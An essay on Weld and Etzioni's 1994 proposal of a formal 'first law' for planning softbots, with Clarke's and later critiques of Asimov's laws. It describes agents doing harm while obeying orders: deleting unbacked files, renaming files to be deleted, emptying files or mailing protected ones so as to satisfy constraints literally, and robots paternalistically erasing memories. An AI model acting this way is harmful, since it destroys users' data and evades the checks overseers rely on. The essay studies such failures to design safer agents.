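# Asimov's First Law as a Planning Constraint: The 1994 Call to Arms and the Replies to It

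## Why did planning researchers want a first law for software agents?

Asimov's First Law of Robotics is a rule from science fiction that forbids robots to harm people. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni (1994) proposed that real software agents should obey a formal version of it. Both were computer scientists at the University of Washington who worked on AI planning, building programs that find sequences of actions to reach a goal. They offered a first version, said it might not be the right one, and listed many open questions for their colleagues.

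The 1994 call to arms begins with two scenarios. In the first, a construction robot is told to fill a pothole. It does so, but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In the second, a softbot (a software robot, which acts by issuing computer commands rather than by driving motors) is told to reduce disk use below 90 per cent. It deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files, the source text of typeset documents, without first backing them up to tape. Both did what their users asked. But there are many ways to fill a pothole or free disk space, the orders don't specify which are acceptable, and sometimes it is better not to carry out an order at all.

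Asimov set out his three laws in the 1942 story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence as long as that conflicts with neither of the others. Weld and Etzioni mainly wanted the ranking, which puts avoiding harm above obedience, and their proposal doesn't use the Third Law. They also defined "harm" broadly, so that it covered deleted files and wasted resources as well as an oil slick on a highway, which may well kill someone. In a footnote they conceded that "The First Law of Agenthood" might have been a better title, since robotics by then dealt mostly with motion and low-level control. Others were interested in the laws too, and Clarke (1993) had just examined their implications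 for information technology in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*.

Four questions organise the 1994 proposal:

- How should one formalise "harm"?
- How can an agent avoid harmful actions tractably, that is, without the computation growing out of hand?
- How should it resolve a conflict between its goals and the need to avoid harm?
- When should it prevent a person from harming herself?

Weld and Etzioni answered the first two questions with definitions and an algorithm, the third with a fixed ranking, and the fourth with little more than a sketch. Part of their motive was social, since they predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers had a credible way to make them safe.

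### Softbots and the danger of planning

Planning researchers were worried about software agents because some were already running. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) described Rodney, a softbot that worked in UNIX, the operating system then common in universities. Rodney acted through commands such as `mv` and `compress`, and got information about files and directories from commands such as `ls` and `pwd`. The user stated a goal, and Rodney worked out which commands to use. For example, a user could tell it to compress, at midnight, every file over ten megabytes that nobody had modified for more than a week, or to watch a bulletin board for posts containing the word "bicycle". Its successor, the Internet Softbot, did the same with e-mail, file transfer and online directories.

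Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, had argued for building software agents, or softbots, because experiments with them cost little and avoid the difficulties of perception and movement while still taking place in a real domain. But in a real domain, a planning error could destroy users' files, a risk that didn't exist in a simulated blocks world.

Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, saw the softbot's ability to plan as the greatest source of danger. The Rodney project had already run into a small version of the problem. Suppose a user asks Rodney to find out which file is named `core-dump`. A planner that accepts any means to a goal can rename `paper.tex` to `core-dump`. If the user then tells Rodney to delete `core-dump`, the paper is lost. Etzioni and colleagues addressed this by labelling some goals "find-out", meaning roughly that Rodney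 should learn a fact without changing it. Another label, "hands-off", told the planner to leave a fact alone, and they suggested using it to stop Rodney from deleting any files. These labels applied only to individual goals, and the laboratory still lacked a general account of which changes an agent should avoid while it pursues some other goal.

### What a classical planner does

A classical planner takes a description of the start state, a goal, and a list of available actions. A state is a list of facts, for instance that `paper.tex` is a file or that a mail archive is compressed. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The precondition of `rm paper.tex` is that the file exists, and its effect is that the file no longer exists. The planner outputs a sequence of actions that leads from the start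 state to a state in which the goal holds.

Real commands need somewhat richer descriptions. Some effects are conditional. Copying a file to a new name, for example, destroys an older file only if one already has that name. Other effects cover a whole class of objects, as when `rm *` deletes every file in a directory. Penberthy and Weld's 1992 paper *UCPOP* presented a planner that handles both kinds, and Weld and Etzioni had this sort of planner in mind for their constraints.

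UCPOP works backwards from the goal. Suppose a user wants to print a compressed old mail file and have it compressed again afterwards. A precondition of printing is that the file is uncompressed, so this becomes a subgoal, and the planner adds an `uncompress` action to achieve it. It also records a link between the two actions, showing that `uncompress` establishes a condition required by `print`. To achieve the second part of the goal, it adds a `compress` action. The plan does not yet specify when `compress` happens, because UCPOP is a partial-order planner, which leaves the order of two actions open until something forces a decision.

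If `compress` ran between `uncompress` and `print`, it would undo the uncompressed state that `print` needs. Planning researchers call this a threat. The planner removes it by placing `compress` after `print`. In other cases, it can place the threatening action earlier or, if the harmful effect is conditional, add a subgoal that keeps the condition from holding. If no repair works, it backtracks and tries a different action.

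A planner already tests whether a new action would undo something the plan needs. Weld and Etzioni wanted to extend this test to conditions the user cares about. The user would state these in constraints such as dont-disturb, which bans making a listed condition false at any point in the plan.

The guarantees planners already had, soundness and completeness, could not rule out harmful side effects. A planner is sound if every plan it produces achieves the goal, given its assumptions, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Etzioni and Weld pointed out that soundness is not enough, because many plans may achieve the same goal with different side effects. For example, a plan that frees disk space by deleting the LaTeX files is sound. Completeness, if anything, makes things worse, because a complete planner will always find a destructive plan when no other plan achieves the goal.

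### The assumptions

The 1994 proposal rests on the standard assumptions of classical planning. The agent has complete and correct information about the start state. Nothing in the world changes unless the agent changes it. Each action is an indivisible step with deterministic effects, so the agent can predict them exactly.

Weld and Etzioni also restricted how the agent describes the world. Its model contains only simple facts about particular objects, with no general laws from which further facts would follow, so the description of an action must list every fact that the action changes. If a robot moves block A from block B to block C, the description has to state that A is no longer on B and, separately, that the top of B is now clear. This avoids what logicians call the ramification problem, the difficulty of deriving an action's indirect consequences, by requiring whoever writes the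 descriptions to list those consequences. That is a lot to ask of them in a theory of harm, because a constraint cannot catch a consequence they forgot to include.

The softbots did not fit these assumptions. Etzioni and colleagues noted that no agent knows the names of all the files on all the machines it can reach, and that its beliefs become outdated as people log in and out and rename or delete things. Rodney dealt with this by gathering information while it planned. The theory of harm therefore applied to a simpler agent than the actual softbots. Weld and Etzioni named relaxing the static-world and complete-information assumptions as their most important open question. No one had yet built the safety mechanism into the Internet Softbot, and Etzioni and Weld described the ideas as preliminary and "as yet unimplemented".

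### The alternatives they rejected

Weld and Etzioni preferred a "satisficing" agent, which accepts any plan that achieves the goal and respects the constraints, to one guided by a utility function. A utility function ranks states of the world by how good they are, so states with lost files would rank low and the agent would look for the plan with the best outcome. Weld and Etzioni objected to the amount of search this requires. A planner that seeks the best plan may have to examine all of them, while a planner with a plain goal can stop at the first plan that works. They admitted that their constraints could express less than a utility function can.

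Weld and Etzioni's objection to planning with utilities was a fair judgement of the tools of 1994. They cited several attempts then under way to make such planning tractable, including earlier work by Etzioni, and many problems remained. The objection is weaker as an argument of principle, because ordinary planning can also take exponential time in the worst case, and a utility function does not oblige anyone to optimise. A designer can set a threshold and take the first plan that meets it, and some probabilistic planners of the period did much the same with a plan's chance of success. Weld and Etzioni had hoped to avoid exhaustive search, but later in their own proposal they found that an agent meant to consume as little as possible of some valuable resource might also need to examine every plan.

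A second option was to require the agent to prove each action harmless before taking it. Designers would specify what the agent must never bring about in a general temporal logic, a formal language for stating what is true at what times. Weld and Etzioni called this approach elegant but computationally intractable. Their objection is hard to dispute for a fully general logic, since no procedure can settle every question of proof in first-order logic, let alone quickly.

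This argument has less force against restricted languages, and some planners of the day already accepted goals about what should hold over stretches of time. Weld and Etzioni rejected these planners because they "seem too inefficient for our needs", but gave no timings. Weld had helped build one of them, ZENO, so the judgment was at least informed. Their own solution also restricted the language, by limiting the content and form of the agent's "theory of injury", much as knowledge representation researchers had made inference tractable by limiting what a program could state.

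The third alternative was to do without planning and build a reactive agent, in which sensing leads more or less directly to action. Rodney Brooks of MIT was the best-known advocate of this approach. An engineer might hope to make such an agent safe by designing its responses carefully. Weld and Etzioni objected that the engineer would have to repeat this work for each of a general-purpose agent's many possible goals, and rebuild the agent for each user with a different idea of harm.

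Both reasons hold for a softbot that takes arbitrary requests. They are much weaker for a machine with one job, such as the pothole robot, because an engineer can reasonably work through its hazards by hand. The description of the rival camp was also a little out of date, since Brooks's *New Approaches to Robotics* had reported work within his approach that used representations, plans and goals. As for the second reason, Weld and Etzioni's approach also needs different constraints for users with different ideas of harm, though rewriting a line of logic is far less trouble than re-engineering an agent.

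They also looked at research on "plan quality" but found little help in it. Most of it was about finding plans with fewer steps, in which one action serves several goals. A plan with fewer steps can easily do more harm. For example, deleting a file takes fewer steps than archiving it first.

### Precursors

Weld and Etzioni acknowledged earlier work on agents that protect things their users never mentioned. They traced a precursor of dont-disturb to Robert Wilensky and, in more detail, to Marc Luria's 1988 Berkeley dissertation, which treated the matter as "goal conflict". *A softbot-based interface to the Internet* cites a 1988 article on the Berkeley UNIX Consultant that Luria co-wrote. The Consultant answered beginners' questions about UNIX in plain English. It could not execute commands, but Etzioni and colleagues mention that it would not answer some questions, such as "how do I crash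 the system?"

Weld and Etzioni credited Kristian Hammond, Timothy Converse and Joshua Grass for restore, the weaker constraint, under which an agent cleans up after itself. Those three had briefly discussed "clean up plans" in a paper on how agents keep their surroundings stable. Weld and Etzioni said their own new contributions were a precise and unified meaning for the two constraints, a way to build them into standard planning algorithms, and an analysis of the computation required.

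Weld and Etzioni gave only one sentence to how all this relates to software safety, the engineering discipline Nancy Leveson surveyed in 1986, and they left the question open. It deserved more attention, because a safety engineer normally examines a program whose flow of control a programmer settled in advance. A softbot assembles a new sequence of commands for each request, so there is no finished sequence to inspect until the user has given the order.

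## What did Roger Clarke conclude about Asimov's laws as engineering rules?

Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, published his analysis in two parts in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, in December 1993 and January 1994. He concluded that a set of rules cannot reliably control robots. In his view, Asimov set out to show that rules would work but ended up showing the opposite in his stories.

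Clarke treated the stories as a thought experiment about a design. The three laws are the specification, and each story shows how a robot built to that specification behaves in some situation. He sorted the results by type of failure rather than by date. He knew that the laws were a literary device, and he quoted Asimov's remark that the ambiguity in their 61 words gave him the conflicts he needed for new plots. But roboticists and software developers had absorbed the laws, so Clarke thought the laws deserved a serious test. He also thought the matter was urgent, because chemical control systems and automated warehouses already acted directly on the world and the line between a robot and a computer was becoming arbitrary. Like Weld and Etzioni, he counted property damage as harm, and he added economic loss and damage to a person's reputation.

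A single fictional case can show that a rule has a gap, as long as the case is coherent. Asimov's stories can't show how often the gap would matter, because he picked situations in which things went wrong. Lee McCauley, a robotics researcher, wrote on his University of Memphis web page, *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, that the same stories, however, make the laws look almost perfect, with failures only in the most improbable circumstances.

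### The defects and the stories that show them

Many of the failures start with ambiguous words. In "Risk" (1955), a robot ordered to pull a bar "firmly" bends it and ruins the controls of a vital experiment, because the robot is far stronger than the person who gave the order. The word "harm" is a bigger problem. The mind-reading robot in "Liar!" (1941) works out that unwelcome truths hurt people, so it tells them whatever they want to hear. The First Law doesn't limit harm to bodily injury, so a robot that knows about feelings has to take hurt feelings into account somehow.

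"Human being" is just as hard to define. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots realise that the First Law protects only those their designers define as human, so a narrow definition would leave real people unprotected. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), robots decide to obey people who are fit to give orders by mind, character and knowledge. One of them then concludes that its fellow robot is a human being, and fitter to give orders than the others.

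Even with clear terms, a robot would need judgement to apply them. In "Robbie" (1940), Asimov's first robot story, the robot snatches a little girl from the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Read strictly, the First Law forbids this. Clarke argued more generally that in many situations every possible action carries some risk to someone, so a robot that took the law literally could do nothing useful. A robot therefore has to decide how much risk to tolerate, but the law provides no measure of acceptable risk and no way to compare a likely small harm to one person with an unlikely grave harm to another. Clarke found the stories inconsistent on such comparisons.

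A robot can also do harm without knowing it. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a character describes how someone could commit murder with two law-abiding robots by telling one to add a chemical to a glass of milk and the other to serve the milk. He complains that roboticists have left key words out of the First Law, which in practice forbids only what a robot knows to be harmful. A classical planner avoids this problem only because its designers assume that it has complete information and that its actions have predictable effects.

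The laws can also conflict with one another. In "Runaround", a robot has a weakly worded order to approach a source of danger and an unusually strong drive to protect itself, so it circles the danger at the distance where the two balance. A single law can produce the same deadlock, for instance when two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one. Asimov's later novels call this state "roblock". In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), advanced robots escape it by choosing at random between equal harms. Clarke similarly recommends that a robot choose arbitrarily, or change something small, such as its position, and evaluate again. This is easy to program, but Clarke also lists the capacity for arbitrary decisions among the reasons why people who delegate control to a robot may be unable to get it back.

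Random choice is less help when the numbers are unequal. The First Law covers each human being separately and has no provision for a terrorist who threatens many lives. Asimov filled the gap in different ways in different stories:

- In "Evidence" (1946), a robot may not judge whether a human being deserves to die, and may not harm even a bad one.
- In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), a machine may do minimal harm to one person in order to save a greater number.
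- In *The Naked Sun*, a robot tells a man that it must guard his safety ahead of another person's.
- In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", robots count heads, because weighing talent or usefulness to society would take so long that they could not act.

These are different rules, and a designer would have to choose one. The text of the First Law does not settle the choice.

The Second Law raises a similar problem because it gives nobody's orders priority, not even those of the robot's owner, so any human being can countermand any other. Two people may give contradictory orders, or the person giving the order may be a child, a criminal, or someone decent who doesn't understand the consequences. Clarke adds an example that Asimov seems not to have explored. In "Robot Dreams" (1986), a robot receives an order not to move, speak or hear until someone says its name. If the other laws have no force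 while a robot waits, an intruder could disable a robotic guard by telling it to wait.

The last group of defects concerns whether a robot has the laws and keeps them. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), officials obtain robots whose First Law lacks the inaction clause, because ordinary robots keep "rescuing" staff from brief and fairly harmless radiation. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it could catch it in time, and then be free not to. Clarke concludes that a partial implementation is dangerous and that somebody must audit robots for compliance. He also worries about robots that outlive their builders' values. Designers would probably scatter those values across a system rather than keep them in one replaceable module, so a later generation would find them hard to change.

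### The extended laws

Clarke noticed that Asimov's robots follow more rules than the three laws contain. He wrote out the missing ones, added the law about humanity that Asimov had introduced in 1985, and arrived at this set:

- **Meta-Law:** a robot may not act unless its actions are subject to the laws.
- **Law Zero:** a robot must neither harm humanity as a whole nor stand by while harm comes to it.
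- **Law One:** the First Law, unless following it would violate a higher law.
- **Law Two:** a robot must obey human beings and, after them, the robots placed over it, unless a higher law forbids it.
- **Law Three:** a robot must protect the robot placed over it and, after that, itself, unless a higher law forbids it.
- **Law Four:** a robot must perform its programmed duties, unless a higher law forbids it.
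- **Procreation Law:** a robot may not help to design or make a robot that is not subject to the laws.

The Meta-Law deals with faulty robots. "Robbie" includes an assurance that a robot would stop working long before a fault could alter its First Law. To make that true, engineers would need a controller that watches for possible breaches and reports them or shuts the robot down. Clarke suspected that this would strain the technology and perhaps logic. Shutting down is also not always safe, because a robot that stopped while carrying someone out of a fire would be allowing a human being to come to harm.

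The First Law takes no account of how many people are harmed. Law Zero corrects this, at least when everybody is at risk, but it also makes harm much harder to judge. In *Robots and Empire*, a roboticist objects that an injury to a person is visible, but nobody can point to humanity, let alone see an injury to it. Clarke also worried about paternalism, because a robot responsible for humanity as a whole has grounds to manage people for their own good. For example, the laws would allow a telepathic robot to erase people's memory of its powers, because knowing about them would cause distress.

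The additions to Laws Two and Three are for robots that work in groups. They mean that a person doesn't have to order each robot separately to obey its overseer, but someone does have to design a chain of command. Clarke thought a simple hierarchy would be a mistake, because even the most senior member should be open to review by some other body.

Law Four saves people from repeating instructions, but because it ranks below Law Two, any passer-by could order a robot away from its work. The Procreation Law stops robots from building robots that aren't subject to the laws, but it requires a robot on the production line to check another machine's compliance, which Clarke had already described as hard for people to do.

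These additions specify who is subject to the laws and which duty comes first, but they do not define "harm", "injure" or "human being", the most troublesome words in the 1940 laws. Clarke admitted that the longer set would make the earlier problems worse and still would not always produce appropriate behaviour. He offered it mainly as a warning about how quickly a short, attractive list grows.

### His advice to information technologists

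Clarke doubted that engineers could build general laws into a machine, so he suggested that they use the content of the laws to guide their own work, from first design to maintenance. The laws protect everyone equally, while organisations usually design a computer system to benefit its owner. He therefore wanted designers to consider everyone a system affects, and pointed to consumer representatives who were already helping to set requirements for electronic payments. For large projects, he expected governments to ask for public impact statements, as they do for major construction.

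He also drew a line between decisions to automate and decisions to leave to people. A structured decision, which a known algorithm can settle from well-defined data, is reasonable to automate. Finding an unknown fault isn't structured in this way. A character in "Risk" remarks that "find out what's wrong" is an order for a man, because nobody can give a robot precise instructions about a flaw they haven't found. Clarke accepted that technology would move this line, and by 1994 knowledge-based programs were already diagnosing faults. But he thought that handing a machine any decision that isn't fully structured invites mishaps. The Rodney softbot was close to that line because it chose its own commands.

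The rest of his advice is ordinary risk management. He said organisations should have fallback and recovery procedures, add a second layer of controls to audit the first, and decide in advance who is liable. In Asimov's world, liability is easy to assign because manufacturers lease robots rather than sell them. Clarke found many gaps in real product liability law, and he wanted technologists to press legislators to fix them and professional societies to revise their codes of ethics.

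Clarke's final verdict goes further than his evidence. The stories show that one short set of rules in everyday language fails in many imaginable cases, but not that every set must fail. Elsewhere, Clarke says only that many of the weaknesses are likely to recur in any robotic code. He also wrote that real laws would need a much more formal approach, though he expected the politics of agreeing on them to produce vague generalities. He did not test a narrow rule about a few listed conditions, the kind Weld and Etzioni had in mind.

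### Later critics and defenders

Around 2006, McCauley e-mailed a handful of working researchers to ask whether engineers could implement the laws, and he published five replies through the University of Memphis. James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon asked what "come to harm" means and how to encode it in a digital computer. Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College pointed out that most robots could not even recognise a person, and that they would also need concepts of harm and intention and the ability to predict the result of each action. Maja Mataric of the University of Southern California reported that robotics textbooks leave the laws out and that real safety software does not divide neatly into a hierarchy of rules, although "the spirit is very much alive and well".

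David Bourne, also of Carnegie Mellon, gave the reply closest to the planners' concerns. He held that it is ultimately impossible to know whether an instruction will crash a program or drive a robot through a person. He still thought a robot should look before it moves its arm, even though looking is itself an action with consequences, and he noted that computers already warn users who try to delete a file. Bourne thus accepted much of Clarke's diagnosis but kept partial checks, which seems the more useful position for an engineer.

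The five replies are a small sample, which McCauley himself called unscientific, but specialists asked about implementing the laws, rather than about the fiction, raised the same difficulties with harm and prediction. In his 2007 paper, McCauley judged the laws impractical and asked roboticists to hold themselves to something like the Hippocratic oath.

In 2009, Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University, who worked on rescue robots, and David Woods of Ohio State University took that shift of responsibility further. Murphy announced their article in CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), where she said that people were taking Asimov's laws seriously as a framework for human–robot interaction and that the hate mail had already started. Woods complained in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that "our cultural view of robots has always been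 anti-people, pro-robot".

Murphy and Woods objected mainly that Asimov's First Law makes the robot responsible for safety. Legally a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever built it, instructed it or failed to stop it. Their first law therefore applies to people, who may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their second law requires a robot to respond to people in ways that suit their roles. It could ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the order. Their third law lets a robot protect itself as long as it can hand over control smoothly.

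The second of these laws improves on Asimov's because it gives a designer a starting point when several people give orders. The first supports Clarke's advice about liability and professional standards, and engineers can meet its requirements, such as fitting recorders and making a robot stop safely when it loses its signal. It is less useful for a softbot. Professional standards can require a developer to test the program, but the program must still choose between deleting and archiving a file when it receives an order no one foresaw. The standards also depend on someone having already decided what counts as harm.

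The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argues in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* (2005) that the laws are morally wrong even if they work. Her example is "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), in which bullies order a robot called Andrew to take off his clothes and dismantle himself. The Second Law requires him to obey, and the First forbids him to resist because he might hurt them. Andrew seems to suffer, to be aware of himself and to want his freedom, so he meets most of the conditions philosophers have proposed for moral standing. In that case, Anderson argues, it is immoral to bind him by laws that make him a slave.

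She then supposes that robots have no moral standing. Immanuel Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people, and she reasons in the same way that laws allowing people to abuse a humanlike robot make them more likely to abuse one another. In a note to the journal version, *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007), she conceded that the laws strictly place no permissions or obligations on human beings, but thought it natural to read them as giving permission. As she acknowledges, the argument depends on how much a robot looks or behaves like a person, so it has little force for a program that compresses old mail files. She objects mostly to the duty of obedience and does not argue that machines should be free to injure people.

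Anderson is more hopeful than Clarke that machines can follow ethical rules. She expects a machine to apply principles more consistently than most people, who get carried away by their emotions. She suggests that a program might learn to rank conflicting duties by generalising from experts' judgements about particular cases. She recommends starting with a program that only advises people and can hand hard cases back to them. The first such program advised health care workers in only one kind of situation. That trial is too small to refute Clarke, but it points to a kind of rule-following he hadn't considered. The 2011 collection *Machine Ethics* reprinted Clarke's article directly before a later version of her argument, Anderson and Anderson's *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011).

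### Clarke and the planners

Clarke appears to have worked separately from the planning researchers. His references include Asimov, other science fiction and writing on computers and society, but no research on planning. His article is most useful as a list of what any set of rules for machines has to handle: vague words, uncertain effects, conflicting duties, competing people, faulty implementations and changing values.

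Weld and Etzioni addressed a small part of that list. They assumed there was no uncertainty about the world, and their scenarios have one user giving one order, so whom to obey and how many people to save do not come up. Their planner also doesn't need a general concept of harm, because it can check whether deleting `paper.tex` violates a listed condition. Whoever chooses those conditions must therefore exercise the judgement that Clarke thought robots would need.

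## How does a dont-disturb constraint define harm?

A dont-disturb constraint defines harm in terms of a condition the user writes down, for example that every file is on disk or on backup tape. The agent does harm if its plan makes that condition false of anything that satisfied it when the agent received its order. Weld and Etzioni call an agent safe if it guarantees that it will respect every such constraint. They meant the constraints for conditions so hazardous that an agent should never cause them, and they mention deleting LaTeX files and handling a gun.

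### The definition

The formal version needs some notation. C is the condition, a sentence of logic that may contain variables such as f, standing for any file. A substitution, written θ, replaces the variables with particular names, so Cθ is the condition as applied to one particular thing, such as `paper.tex`. The plan is a sequence of actions A₁, …, Aₙ. The description of the world at the start is w₀, and wⱼ is the description after the jth action. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so w₀ ⊨ Cθ means that Cθ is true according to the start description. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if:

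> for every step j from 1 to n and every substitution θ, if w₀ ⊨ Cθ, then wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The constraint applies only to things for which the condition held at the start. For each of them, the condition must still hold after every action.

The printed definition also contains the phrase "for all sentences C". Taken literally, this would stop the agent from making any true sentence false, and so from changing anything. The examples make sense only if C is the one sentence named in the constraint.

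If a plan leaves the order of some actions open, every order it allows has to pass the test.

### Files and backup tapes

The main example in the 1994 paper is a constraint against deleting files that are not on tape:

> dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the condition is that f is on tape or f is a file on the disk. There are four possible starting points for any name f:

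| Name | On disk at start? | On tape at start? | Does the condition hold at start? | What the constraint requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `paper.tex` | yes | no | yes | The agent may delete it only after copying it to tape |
| `thesis.tex` | yes | yes | yes | The agent may remove either copy, but not both |
| `old-notes.tex` | no | yes | yes | The agent may not erase the tape copy unless it first puts the file back on disk |
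| `scratch.tmp` | no | no | no | Nothing; the agent may create this file and delete it again |

Suppose the plan is the single action `rm paper.tex`. The condition holds of `paper.tex` in w₀ because the file is on disk. It is false in w₁ because the file is on neither disk nor tape, so the plan fails. If the plan instead archives the file before deleting it, the file is on both disk and tape in w₁ and on tape in w₂. The condition then holds throughout, so the plan passes.

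A constraint on isa(f, file) alone would forbid deleting any file that existed at the start, which would make a softbot fairly useless for freeing disk space. The "or" in the full condition lets the agent give up one safeguard as long as the other is in place.

### Gore's files and the start state

The other example in the paper concerns a user called Gore, whose files should all be read-protected, so that other people cannot read them. His `.plan` file, which people on UNIX systems used to tell others what they were working on, is already readable when the order arrives. Weld and Etzioni's constraint requires the agent to avoid creating "additional violations", so the agent must not make any of the protected files readable, but it does not have to protect `.plan`.

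This works only because the definition tests the condition one file at a time. If it tested the sentence "all of Gore's files are read-protected" as a whole, `.plan` would already make that sentence false, and the constraint would not stop the agent from exposing all of Gore's files.

To forbid handling a gun, a designer has to restate the ban as a condition on states, such as "the agent is not holding a gun". If the agent is already holding one when the order arrives, the condition is false from the start, so the constraint also allows the agent to keep the gun, or to put it down and pick it up again.

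The reference state is the state of the world when the agent receives a command, so it resets with each command. A file the agent created yesterday already exists when today's command arrives, so the tape constraint now protects it. Earlier damage also becomes part of the reference state. If someone made Gore's letters readable last night, the agent has no duty to hide them this morning. Rodney could also accept requests that ran indefinitely, such as watching bulletin boards. If such a request counts as one command, then while it runs, the tape constraint does not protect any files the agent has created since it began.

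Whether new files are protected also depends on how the designer words the condition. Gore's constraint could read "if Gore owns f, then f is read-protected". Gore does not own a file that doesn't exist yet, so this conditional is vacuously true of an unused file name at the start. If the substitutions include unused names, the constraint forbids the agent from creating a readable file owned by Gore. The tape condition is false of an unused name that is not on tape, so it does not protect new files. A designer could easily miss this difference because the two constraints look equally protective.

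### Breaking a condition and mending it

The definition applies to every step of a plan, so a plan violates the constraint even if it repairs the damage before it ends. For example, the agent may not make one of Gore's protected files readable, copy it, and then protect it again.

The same rule can also determine the order of a plan's steps. Suppose a plan gives Gore a readable file and also read-protects that file. The plan passes if the agent protects the file first, but fails if it hands the file over first, because Gore then owns a readable file for one step. A plan that leaves the order open also fails until the planner puts the protection first.

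This strictness is hard to justify for many conditions in classical planning, which assumes that the agent is the only cause of change and that its actions always work. Under those assumptions, nobody can read Gore's file during the lapse, and the repair is certain to follow. The rule is more useful in the real world, where another user may be logged in or the machine may crash between two commands. It also makes sense when the brief event is itself the harm, as when a robot fires a gun.

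For other conditions, dont-disturb rules out sensible work. Printing a compressed mail file requires uncompressing it temporarily, which dont-disturb(compressed(f)) would forbid. Likewise, the pothole robot can't bring the steamroller onto the road to fill the hole if it must keep the highway clear. Weld and Etzioni offered a weaker constraint, restore, for conditions that need to hold again only when the work is done.

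Whoever describes the actions decides what counts as a step, and the description leaves out the state of the world during an action. If a designer puts "make readable, copy, protect again" in a single script and describes it as one action, the file is protected before and after that action. The plan therefore satisfies the constraint, even though the computer does exactly what it did when the steps were described separately.

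### What a constraint does not name

A constraint protects only the facts in its condition. In UNIX, the command `cp /dev/null paper.tex` empties a file without deleting it. The text is gone, but `paper.tex` is still a file on the disk, so the tape constraint is satisfied. A stale backup can cause a similar loss. If the agent copied `thesis.tex` to tape and the student has been writing for six months since, "written to tape" may still be true in the agent's description, and the agent may delete those six months of work.

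The same constraint can also forbid harmless actions. The paper's notation identifies a file by its name, such as `paper.tex`. If the listed effects of a renaming command include `paper.tex` no longer being a file, renaming it to `draft.tex` violates the constraint, even though the file's contents are unchanged. Rodney's own representation avoided this by treating a file as an object and its name as a separate fact about that object.

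A designer can repair the tape constraint by including the file's text in the condition: "f contains text x, or the tape holds a copy of f with text x". Every version present at the start would then have to survive in the file or on the tape, which rules out both the emptied file and the stale backup. But the agent would have to make a backup before correcting a spelling mistake, and somebody would have to write action descriptions that track file contents.

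Gore's constraint has a similar gap. If the softbot has permission to read his protected files, it could mail a copy of one to a newspaper without changing the protection on the original, and the plan would satisfy the constraint. The designer wanted to protect Gore's privacy but constrained only file permissions, and privacy depends on more than those. The formal definition determines exactly whether a plan violates a condition, but it doesn't help the designer find the right conditions.

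### Why the constraints cannot conflict

Weld and Etzioni included the start state in the definition partly so that constraints could never contradict one another. The simplest proof uses the empty plan. The definition restricts each step from 1 to n, and the empty plan has no steps, so it satisfies any set of dont-disturb constraints from any start state.

Most planning research used constraints that require an agent to make a condition true over some stretch of time. Weld and Etzioni contrast dont-disturb constraints with these behavioural constraints of Mark Drummond and others. Rodney accepted similar requests, which Etzioni and colleagues called "maintain" goals. For example, a user could ask Rodney to keep every file in a directory readable and writable by a group of colleagues, and it would keep trying to do so.

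Two such demands can conflict. Suppose one constraint requires every file in a shared directory to be readable, another requires all of Gore's files to be read-protected, and Gore owns a file in that directory. If nobody may move the file or change its owner, no agent can satisfy both constraints. The dont-disturb versions don't conflict, because the agent can satisfy both by leaving the file as it was at the start, whether readable or protected.

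A designer would like to find such clashes before running the agent, but Weld and Etzioni point out that this problem is undecidable for ordinary behavioural constraints, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. They argue by reduction from a known result. Any sentence of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", can be turned into the constraint "keep this sentence true". Asking whether an agent could ever satisfy that constraint is the same as asking whether the sentence can be true, and logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can answer that question for every sentence.

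Some of this advantage comes from the simpler language rather than from the start state. A dont-disturb condition may not contain functions, and in the paper's examples every variable means "for all". A program can check whether a set of such sentences is consistent, because it needs to consider only a finite number of named things. The consistency of ordinary behavioural constraints in the same restricted language would therefore be decidable too, although the check could take a very long time. Unlike dont-disturb constraints, though, they could still conflict with one another or require something the agent cannot bring about, such as protecting a file it has no permission to change.

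Consistency among constraints is a weak guarantee, because it doesn't ensure that the agent can carry out the user's order. If the disk is 95 per cent full, the empty plan breaks no constraint, but it frees no space. A designer could even list every fact and its opposite as constraints, which would be consistent but would prevent the agent from ever changing anything. Still, because the agent can always decline to act, it never has to choose which constraint to break, as Asimov's robots must when two people are in equal danger.

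### The claim about contradictions

To show that their definition is safe from inconsistency, Weld and Etzioni give an extreme case, dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The condition is a contradiction, but they say the constraint is legal and forbids the agent to change the truth value of any instance of P.

Checking this against the paper's own definition gives a different result, though the check does not come from any published source. The definition protects a condition only if it held at the start. A contradiction never holds in a consistent description of the world, so there is nothing to protect. Every plan therefore satisfies the constraint, which does not freeze P.

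Keeping a property P unchanged takes two constraints. Under dont-disturb(P(x)), whatever has P at the start must keep it, and under dont-disturb(¬P(x)), whatever lacks P at the start must continue to lack it. No single condition built from P(x) alone does both, because "P(x) and not P(x)" is never true and "P(x) or not P(x)" is always true, so neither forbids anything.

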